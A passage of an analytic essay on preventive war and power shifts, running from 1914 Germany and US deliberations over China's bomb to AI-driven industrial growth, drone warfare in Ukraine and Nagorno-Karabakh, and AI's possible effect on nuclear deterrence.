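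According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany's war was preventive but finds much the same thinking in Russia and France. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014) describes the old view of full German responsibility as eroding. Riezler's diary also requires caution because he or someone else later rewrote some of the entries for July and August 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt*. But Moltke's warnings do not depend on the diary, nor does the Bavarian ambassador's report, in which Bethmann said that Russia was "becoming more dangerous". German leaders' fear of Russia was probably genuine, but it had existed for years without causing a war, and it did so only when combined with a crisis and an optimistic general staff.

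### Washington and the Chinese bomb

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China "would so upset the world political scene" as to be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to show that the armed forces drew up plans for air attacks, the CIA studied sabotage, and Kennedy mused about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy China's nuclear plants. William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also mentioned an "accidental drop". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) interprets this as a bombing, perhaps arranged with Moscow, but cites no record of anyone discussing the idea.

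In the early 1960s, Kennedy worried that a Chinese nuclear bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. China was not a fast-growing rival at the time. It was recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and on Maddison's figures its output in 1964 was hardly above that of 1960, while America's had grown by a fifth. The Chinese economy was shrinking relative to the American one by about 4 percent a year.

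Kennedy wanted Soviet help in stopping China's nuclear program, and so did his military advisers. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent a long list of options, from propaganda and blockade to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic", mainly because China might retaliate and could break any promise it made under pressure. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and Chinese acquiescence. But when Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow that July, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a nuclear China would become more restrained.

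Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, then proposed commando raids on the plants. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a place as remote as Baotou without being shot down, and he did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", like the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

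Meanwhile Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, had worked out what a Chinese bomb would change, which nobody around Kennedy had done. He concluded that it would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states". American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would have to stay cautious. According to an October 1963 study from the same department, described by the National Security Archive, the bomb's military value to China was mainly as a deterrent against attack.

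In April 1964 Johnson assessed an attack on China's nuclear plants. He acknowledged real benefits, since destroying the plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build its own bomb. But he estimated that an attack would delay China's program by only about four or five years. China would rebuild underground with better air defenses, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States also might not know where all the important plants were.

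American analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the plant at Baotou for a reactor that made it. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it was producing satisfactory material by January 1964, and a sabotage team sent only to Baotou would have left it running.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" to stop China's nuclear program, though they left open a joint attack with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, that he already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16. Burr and Richelson give several reasons for the decision, including Johnson's election campaign as the peace candidate and his wish to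 keep China out of the Vietnam War. They think probably no one would now dispute that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued in December 1964 that Robert Johnson had underrated the threat from China's nuclear program, because losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. The Soviet Union repeatedly rebuffed American approaches about the program, but threatened action against it in 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border.

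### Britain makes room for the United States

On Maddison's estimates, the American and British economies were about the same size in 1870. By 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times as large as the British one, having gained on it by 2 percent a year. Britain was the world's leading power in 1870 and had fought the United States twice.

Britain gave way to the United States rather than fight it a third time. In December 1895 President Cleveland announced that the United States would decide for itself where the border between Venezuela and British Guiana lay, and would resist any British attempt to cross it. Britain accepted arbitration. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over a canal in Central America, and in 1903 the British judge on a joint tribunal sided with the Americans over Alaska's border with Canada. In practice, British naval planners stopped counting the American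 fleet among those they had to match.

British leaders knew that the United States was overtaking Britain. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote in 1902 that "America is bound to forge ahead", and that Britain could have cut the United States down to a manageable size only by intervening in its Civil War. He understood the logic of preventive war but thought the chance to act on it had passed forty years earlier.

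Organski argues that the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it was satisfied with the order Britain had built. This is partly persuasive, but satisfaction is easier to recognize in hindsight. In 1895, when Cleveland was threatening Britain, the United States did not look clearly satisfied. In Copeland's theory, trade explains the peace, because Britain bought much of its food from the United States, had invested heavily there and had no reason to expect the Americans to cut it off.

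Geography and American restraint probably mattered at least as much. The United States turned little of its wealth into weapons, and in 1914 the British fleet still had more than twice the tonnage of the American fleet. American demands concerned the Western Hemisphere, where Britain could retreat without endangering itself, while Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea. A war with the United States would also have exposed Canada, which Britain had little hope of defending. So Britain gave in to American coercion more than once, but it could see roughly how far American demands would go.

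### China since 1990

China's rise has been much faster. China produced about 4 percent of world output in 1990 and 19 percent in 2024, according to International Monetary Fund figures adjusted for price differences, while the American share fell from about 21 percent to 15. At market exchange rates, China's share rose from under 2 percent to about 17, while the American share stayed near 26 percent. China's output grew relative to America's by nearly 6 percent a year on the first measure and about 7 percent on the second.

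For years American presidents encouraged China's growth. Bill Clinton pushed in 2000 for permanent normal trade relations with China, which joined the World Trade Organization the next year. He and his successors expected trade to make China richer and more cooperative. The official tone changed in 2017, when the National Security Strategy called China a revisionist power. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

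This is a reaction to a rising rival, but it falls far short of war. One reason is that China, like the United States before 1914, has converted only part of its growth into arms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending in 2024 at about a third of America's. Another reason is that China and the United States have both had nuclear weapons throughout.

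Organski's theory suggests that the most dangerous years may be just beginning. China's output, adjusted for prices, passed that of the United States around the middle of the 2010s, but at market exchange rates it is still about two-thirds of American output. Copeland would worry more about the export controls. They protect the American lead, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to expect worse access to foreign technology, and Chinese officials already complain more about exclusion than about American growth.

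### How far AI scenarios lie outside the record

Suppose AI made one country's output grow 30 percent a year relative to another's, which is close to the average pace in the extreme runs of Sytsma's model. The last column of the table shows how long that growth gap would take to shift the balance as much as each episode did.

| Episode | What is compared | Rival's relative gain per year | Same shift at 30% a year |
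|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Germany, 1900–1913 | total output | 0.2% | 6 weeks |
| Russia and Germany, planned for 1914–1917 | peacetime army | about 12% | 15 months |
| China and the United States, 1960–1964 | total output | −4% | none (China lost ground) |
| The United States and Britain, 1870–1913 | total output | 2% | 3 years and 3 months |
| China and the United States, 1990–2024 | total output, price-adjusted | nearly 6% | about 7 years |

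Even China's rise, the fastest large economic shift among these cases, was only about a fifth as fast as the hypothetical AI-driven one. The Russian army program comes closest, but it was due to last only about three years and involved only soldiers.

A crude way to estimate how such a gap could change the odds in a war is to assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output, and that they start with equal output. One year at America's pace before 1914 would raise the rising state's chance from 50 percent to 50.5, and one year at China's pace would raise it to about 51.4. One year at 30 percent would raise it to 56.5, just short of the point at which the declining state attacked in the worked example of Fearon's model, and two years would raise it to nearly 63. Real odds depend on much else, and a new factory affects them only once it makes something an army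 can use.

The theories differ on whether this extra speed is dangerous. If parity is the problem, a fast transition might be safer because it ends sooner. Suppose two states are roughly equal while one has between 80 and 125 percent of the other's output. If the rising state gains 2 percent a year on its rival, they stay in that range for about 22 years; at 30 percent, they stay in it for 20 months. After that, the weaker side can no longer expect to win. On Copeland's theory, those 20 months are the most dangerous period, because the declining state can see that it is about to lose its last good chance. The German case supports Copeland, since Moltke wanted war because he thought Germany could still win. Few other governments have faced a comparable deadline, so the evidence is limited.

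### Why some rises led to war and others did not

Economic growth alone did not lead leaders to consider attacking a rival in any of the four episodes. German and American leaders were each watching a particular military program: Russia's army expansion, expected to finish around 1917, and China's first nuclear test, expected around the mid-1960s. Each could imagine an attack that might succeed before then. Britain had no comparable target, since no raid could have undone the growth of the American economy.

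German generals told Bethmann that Germany could win a war now but would soon be unable to, and an ally in crisis was waiting for his answer. Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers faced no such crisis when they considered attacking China's nuclear program. The Joint Chiefs warned of escalation, Khrushchev would not help, and Robert Johnson explained why the United States would still be much stronger than China after a Chinese nuclear test. The American lead was so large that waiting carried little risk. A government that expected its rival's lead to grow without limit could not reassure itself in the same way.

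The states in the peaceful cases also had plenty of time. Britain could give up its claims in the Americas one dispute at a time over eight years, seeing each time that the United States did not go on to demand something closer to home. Robert Johnson's studies of a single weapon took about eighteen months, from autumn 1962 to April 1964. With a 30 percent gap in annual growth, the balance he was assessing would have shifted by nearly half before he finished.

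## Automated factories and drone forces

In 1914 German leaders feared the soldiers and railways that Russia's economy was paying for much more than the economy itself. A country that grew quickly through AI would likewise alarm its rivals most if it could quickly turn that growth into weapons. AI could speed up that conversion by taking over factory work. This might start an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines without needing people to run them.

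Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide this transformation into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labor. An AI with the skills of a good production engineer could reorganize an assembly line and coach a novice through each weld. The same staff would then make more, but the number of workers would still limit a country's output. The second phase is autonomous replicators, robots and factories that together can make more robots and factories. The last is atomically precise manufacturing, which is so far beyond today's technology that developing it may require superintelligence.

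### How fast factories could multiply

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast growth would be once robots can do the physical work. It assumes AI that can do what people do at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or other new technology. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labor at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

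Binder uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves, including the robots and chips that replace workers. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The American economy grows far more slowly today partly because there are no workers to staff extra factories. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

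The boom would start slowly, because the robots and the machine tools to build them hardly exist yet. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. After six years, a follower two years behind would have half the leader's electricity. That gap would be serious, but the follower could foresee it.

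Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since those whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining one. This argument works if the remaining task is packing boxes, but less well if it takes ten years to learn. Input-output tables may also miss bottlenecks such as ASML's chip-printing machines, because they record what industries buy and not what their engineers know. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform manufacturing but calls it cartoonish to picture humanoid robots simply replacing factory workers. Yearly doubling is probably best read as the growth that physical inputs would allow if politics and missing know-how did not limit it.

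### From output to arms

Suppose two countries start with equal output, but one country's output doubles every year and the other's every two and a half years. After five years, the leader's output has grown 32-fold and the follower's fourfold, so the leader produces eight times as much.

Its armed forces would not be eight times as strong, because armies fight largely with what they already own. Suppose that each country always spends the same share of output on arms, that it starts with a stockpile worth ten years of current arms production, and that nothing wears out:

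| Years | Leader's output relative to follower's | Leader's stockpile relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.6 |

Ships and tanks last for decades, so the follower's existing stockpile protects it for a while. But armies use up small drones quickly, so the number available depends almost entirely on current production, and a country that makes eight times as many can soon fly eight times as many. A shift from tanks to drones would therefore make the military balance follow the industrial balance much more closely.

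Arming early also slows growth. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests all its output grows 32-fold in five years, while one that reinvests only half doubles every 20 months and grows eightfold. If a country spent the other half on weapons throughout, its annual weapons production after five years would be four times its original total output. If it instead reinvested everything for five years and then switched half its output to weapons, it would produce sixteen times its original output in weapons each year. No country could reinvest everything, since people have to eat, but a leader still does best by building factories first and weapons later. Its rival would see a peaceful, lightly armed country that was about to become far stronger. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and the best time for the rival to attack would be before the switch.

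The switch might be slow, though. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can learn to use it. He suspects that AI's most important military effect may come from who uses it to make their arms industry radically more efficient, which depends more on government and society than on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used more systematically in the Second.

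A country's wealth is a poor guide to how many drones it can produce. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that by mid-2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through a program meant to speed up production, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000. Ukraine, whose economy is a tiny fraction of the size of America's, made about four million in 2025. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether a country could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate because of its huge manufacturing base.

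### A war that ended before Armenia could adapt

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in 44 days and took nearly a third of Nagorno-Karabakh, according to Small Wars Journal. Armenians had controlled the disputed region since the 1990s. After six days, Azerbaijan claimed to have destroyed 250 armored vehicles, about as many artillery pieces and 39 air-defense systems. The Dupuy Institute's *Results from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) put the dead at 4,000 or more.

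European Security & Defence (2021) called the Second Nagorno-Karabakh War the first modern war decided primarily by unmanned weapons. The most important were the Turkish TB2, an armed drone, and the Israeli Harop, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. But the same article considers Azerbaijan's victory unsurprising given the forces on each side. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* stresses the role of missiles and rocket artillery, both old and new, alongside the drones. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, suggests that the key may have been electronic warfare, which blinded Armenian radar and left air defenses open to attack.

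*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) examined the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya and Syria and concluded that drones are vulnerable to attack, need costly equipment and trained operators, and can lose their targets if the enemy hides. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* adds that drones worked in these wars only for skilled, well-equipped forces fighting much weaker ones. The analyst Michael Kofman, as reported in *Military lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2020), saw in that war an old lesson about what airpower does to a large army with poor air defenses. He expected anti-drone defenses to catch up eventually.

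Azerbaijan's technical lead over Armenia may well have been temporary, since anyone can buy drones and better radar. But Azerbaijan used the lead to take territory that Armenia could not win back. The 2020 war lasted 44 days, too short a time for Armenia to catch up. Armenia still had not caught up in September 2023, when Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day and nearly all the Armenians who lived there fled. A state that fears a rival's new weapon has to ask whether it can copy the weapon before the rival gets what it wants.

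### Four years of copying in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for both sides to adapt repeatedly. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Ukraine's total production reached 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Horowitz and colleagues expected 5 to 6 million for 2026, below the official target of 7 million.

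This is roughly as fast as Binder's automated economy would grow, and Ukraine did it with human workers. The comparison has limits, because Ukraine was expanding production of one simple product from almost nothing and importing many of the parts. Nearly all its drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 percent still did in 2025. Growth is also slowing, from 2.75-fold in 2024 to 1.75-fold in 2026 even if Ukraine meets its target. Money seems to limit production more than labor does. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put annual capacity at more than 8 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator steers by live video.

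An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. At $400 each, seven million would cost $2.8 billion, about 0.3 percent of annual US military spending. A country could therefore fall far behind economically and still afford large numbers of them.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75 to 85 percent of front-line casualties to drones. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defense ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January 1 and October 25, or about 1,000 a day. A government at war has reason to exaggerate, although the ministry says it has video of every strike.

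The ministry counted about 1,130 Russian casualties a day in April and 1,110 a day in October, so any large increase in Ukraine's drone production over the year barely shows in the casualty figures. Forces News (2026) reported that General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wanted the drone forces to inflict up to 50,000 casualties a month by the end of the year. The highest monthly count through October was just under 34,000. Russian troops had learned to move in smaller groups, which gave each drone fewer targets. Weather helps them too. When Russia attacked under fog on November 13, Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

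Russia also copied Ukraine by creating a separate drone force, which Ukrainian intelligence put at 80,000 soldiers at the start of 2026, with plans for 165,000 by the end of the year. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* reported that Syrskyi said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, which would match Ukraine's entire target. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, said in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that Ukraine's small drone units were most effective when Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own.

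Ukraine's Western rockets became less effective in the same way. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports data the Ukrainian military gave RUSI on GMLRS guided rockets. Nearly 70 percent hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only 8 percent in 2025. At that last rate, Ukraine needed about nine times as many rockets for each hit as in 2022.

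The advantage has moved back and forth as a result. Russia took 31 to 34 percent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press, while its casualties fell. Then Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and kept making small gains through the spring. By autumn Russian losses had reached a monthly record. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) attributes this partly to orders to take places by fixed dates while peace talks continued. On December 6 Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukrainian losses had fallen by 25 percent in four months even though his forces were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*).

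None of these leads has proved decisive, but Russia could copy Ukraine partly because it had factories, money and the same Chinese suppliers. Russia took three years to make the rockets less effective, and in that time an economy that doubles every year would grow eightfold. A country whose rival made eight times as much of everything might learn just as quickly as Russia did but still be unable to produce what it had learned to build.

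### Whether AI would favor the defender

Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders on land. To take territory, an attacker has to cross ground and expose its forces, so better surveillance and more accurate fire should hurt it more than they hurt troops in prepared positions. AI could also give defenders remotely controlled mines. If he is right, a richer country would find conquest harder than one would expect from its output, and neither side would gain much by striking first.

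The front in Ukraine mostly fits this view. Re: Russia describes a "dead zone" up to 20 kilometers wide, in which drones make it virtually impossible for either army to gather a large force without the enemy finding and attacking it. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* puts its depth at up to 25 kilometers from the line of contact. Drones also protect cities. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones accounted for 70 percent of the Shahed attack drones brought down around Kyiv.

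Fearon also expects delays in production and training to reduce the advantage of surprise, because they give the other side time to respond. He thinks the threat of hacking could discourage attacks too. A commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has hacked his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, and attacking is usually more complicated than defending.

Scale could undo part of the defender's advantage. An attacker needs about three times the defender's strength, according to an old military rule of thumb. In the example of the two economies, the leader reaches three to one in drone production after a little over two and a half years, and in total stockpile after a little over five. The rule is crude, but it suggests that an advantage for defenders would delay the leader's dominance without preventing it. An attacker's exposure while advancing also matters less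 when it sends robots, because a government can lose thousands of them without any soldiers dying. If only a tenth of an attacker's drones get through, as in Ukraine's strikes on Russia, a country with ten times as many drones can accept the loss.

Drones have already helped attackers in Ukraine get through defenses by cutting defenders off from supplies and information, although the gains were small and slow. The Institute for the Study of War describes how Russian drones struck supply routes and robotic delivery vehicles behind the front, isolating Ukrainian positions until small groups of infantry could slip between them. Ukraine's advances in 2026 depended partly on hitting Russian radar and jamming equipment, which left Russian units less able to detect or stop the attacks that followed.

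Hacking might shift the military balance much faster than new factories could. Fearon concedes that if only one side had AI that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems, its conventional forces could become far more powerful, at least for a while, though he does not know whether this is realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure in their list of weapons that could bring subnuclear dominance. Such a weapon would avoid most of the delays that reassure Fearon, because software needs no new factory, but an army would still have to exploit the confusion before the victim repaired its systems.

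Fearon thinks all this matters only against non-nuclear opponents and for less vital territory, because nuclear weapons would still protect a great power's core territory. He thinks better targeting could help a state seize contested land in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

### War at machine speed

Automated forces could also start a war that neither government had chosen. A patrol drone might misread a signal and fire, an enemy system might strike the drone's base in response, and the exchange could spread before anyone understood how it began. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but there is no similar mechanism that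 can pause two hostile armies.

Kasapoğlu describes the war in Ukraine as "a battle fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". That description fits the fighting better than the decision to widen the war. For example, if jamming cuts its link, Ukraine's TFL-1 system can continue alone toward a target that a person has already chosen.

Recent accidents and incursions have not led to a wider war. Horowitz and colleagues mention an explosion in a Romanian port after electronic warfare sent a Ukrainian naval drone off course. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland then asked its NATO allies for formal consultations. These cases are mildly encouraging about stray drones, but they provide little evidence about a flash war, because officials had time to decide what to do next and no automated system had the authority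 to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend crisis hotlines and routine exchanges between armed forces to prevent misunderstandings. A hotline would have suited the Romanian accident, since one government could call another and explain, but it would be of little use in a clash that lasted seconds. For such clashes, they want humans to explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks while machines handle smaller engagements. They worry that officers could end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept".

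A rule like this depends on where the line falls. Shooting down one drone is a small engagement, but shooting down every drone over a disputed strait might look like the start of an invasion. Waiting for approval is also dangerous if the enemy can destroy the waiting force first, as with Fearon's two gunslingers. A government could wait more easily if its forces could survive a first strike. Fearon recommends building conventional missile forces this way, with submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to find. Ukraine has similarly protected its drone industry by spreading production across many small workshops, and repeated Russian strikes have not meaningfully reduced its output.

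## Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it over anything vital. His example is North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea, about 7 percent as many as the United States, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before 1945, such a country would have needed another great power's help to hold off a determined great power. Today even the United States could not safely invade North Korea, because it might respond with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that outproduced its rivals eight to one in drones would threaten mainly states without nuclear weapons.

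Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument should be at least as strong for AI short of superintelligence. He objects to debates in which one side can imagine any capability it likes. He concedes that an AI able to brainwash the officers who control a country's missiles would defeat nuclear deterrence, but adds that that country would have worse problems.

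### Why North Korea is hard to invade

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons are revolutionary more because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because of the size of the explosion. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on how its forces compared with its enemy's, and so on its population and economy. The safety of a state with a secure second strike depends much less on this comparison. AI-driven growth would give a rival more factories, tanks and drones, but these would not stop that state's warheads.

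The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it make the Kim family give up their own. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. AI would have to produce extraordinary growth to open a similar gap between the United States and China.

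North Korea is a somewhat weak test of the theory because nuclear weapons are not the only thing deterring an invasion. It first tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half century before that. Its conventional weapons can devastate Seoul, as Fearon acknowledges, and China would not welcome American troops on its border. Russia may be a better test. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and NATO countries have armed Ukraine for years, but none has sent its army to drive the Russians out. President Biden said he wanted to avoid a third world war.

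### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which a bigger and stronger wrestler can throw an opponent who cares more about winning. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go further wins. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the prize matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

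Suppose that each side would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war, and that a side that backs down loses whatever the prize is worth to it. A government that compares average outcomes will hold out until the risk of war, as a percentage, equals the value it places on the prize. If the prize is the survival of one side's government, it might be worth 50 to that side and 2 to the other. The first side would then accept a risk of up to 50 percent and the second only 2 percent, however large its economy. But if the prize is an island worth 2 to both, they would accept the same risk, and the outcome may depend on whose troops are already there.

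Conventional strength still matters in disputes like this. A country with a decent navy can respond to the loss of an island with a blockade, but one whose navy would be destroyed within hours has to accept the loss or make nuclear threats. During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if necessary because it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe. One country's conventional dominance could likewise bring nuclear threats into smaller disputes, even if it never made conquest possible. Fearon does not claim that nuclear weapons abolish war between great powers, and he lists Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan among the issues over which states might care enough to run the risk.

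### Allies, borders and trade

A nuclear arsenal protects its owner better than it protects the owner's allies. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on an American promise to defend them. In Fearon's auction, the United States would be risking its own cities for an ally's territory, so an enemy might doubt that it would bid very high. American troops in both countries make the promise more believable, but they help less if a rival's conventional forces could overwhelm them quickly.

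An ally that stopped believing it would be defended might build its own nuclear weapons. These would eventually make it safer, but only once they worked. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The spread of nuclear weapons might therefore limit one country's dominance in the long run but provoke preventive attacks in the meantime.

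Nuclear powers are sometimes attacked. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points to Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia, some on targets connected with its nuclear forces, and to Iranian missiles fired at Israeli cities. Ukraine also occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months from August 2024. India and Pakistan struck far across each other's borders in May 2025, and according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. These cases fit the auction fairly well, since none of the attackers came close to overthrowing a nuclear-armed government. But they show how much violence can occur short of that, and a state with far better conventional forces could inflict much more.

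Nuclear threats are also a poor answer to economic pressure. A government cannot plausibly threaten to destroy a city because a foreign company refuses to sell it chips. Winter-Levy thinks sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a very mixed record, at best, of forcing nuclear powers to make concessions. Still, a rival can make a country poorer and less influential without getting it to concede anything.

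The Soviet Union is the clearest case of this. It had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, two years after losing control of Eastern Europe. Few great powers have ever declined so steeply in peacetime, yet Soviet leaders did not start a war to save the power that their warheads had failed to preserve. Mikhail Gorbachev's convictions were a large part of the reason, and it was presumably also easier to let go of an empire when nobody was likely to invade Russia afterward. This is only one case, but it supports Fearon on the most important question here, whether a nuclear power in decline will attack.

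Among AGI's possible effects on national security, Fearon worries most that it will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and that it will make propaganda better at destroying trust in governments. A nuclear arsenal offers little protection against either.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

All of this assumes that enough weapons would survive an attack. In *The end of mutual assured destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the command systems that deliver the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles. Any of these could turn subnuclear dominance into a strategic monopoly. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could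 undo mutual deterrence, and warns that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, however, think deterrence will probably survive.

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far in it, and the ocean is getting noisier as shipping grows. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for traces of a wake on the surface. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones.

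A country can cheaply protect its submarines by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, where their own forces can guard them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But a country can fall behind in protecting its deterrent for years. The United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter. No war followed in that case, and the United States never came close to finding every Soviet nuclear weapon.

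Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, are probably easier for AI to find. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and machine learning is well suited to recognizing a known type of truck in millions of pictures. But the attacker still has to hit the truck, and a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. At 60 kilometers an hour, a launcher can get 30 kilometers away in that time, so in open country the attacker would have to cover about 2,800 square kilometers. Cutting the delay to ten minutes, perhaps by firing from closer, would shrink the area to about 300 square kilometers. In either case, a launcher that drove 50 percent faster would more than double the area. Its owner can also hang netting over roads or build decoy trucks.

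To disarm a nuclear-armed country, an attacker has to find and destroy all of its weapons. Suppose the country has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each one. Nobody could measure these odds in advance, because no one can rehearse the attack. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds for thousands of untested steps that must all work the first time. Lalwani imagines telling a president that AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and wonders whether the president would believe it, let alone stake the country on it.

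### Geist's argument from deception

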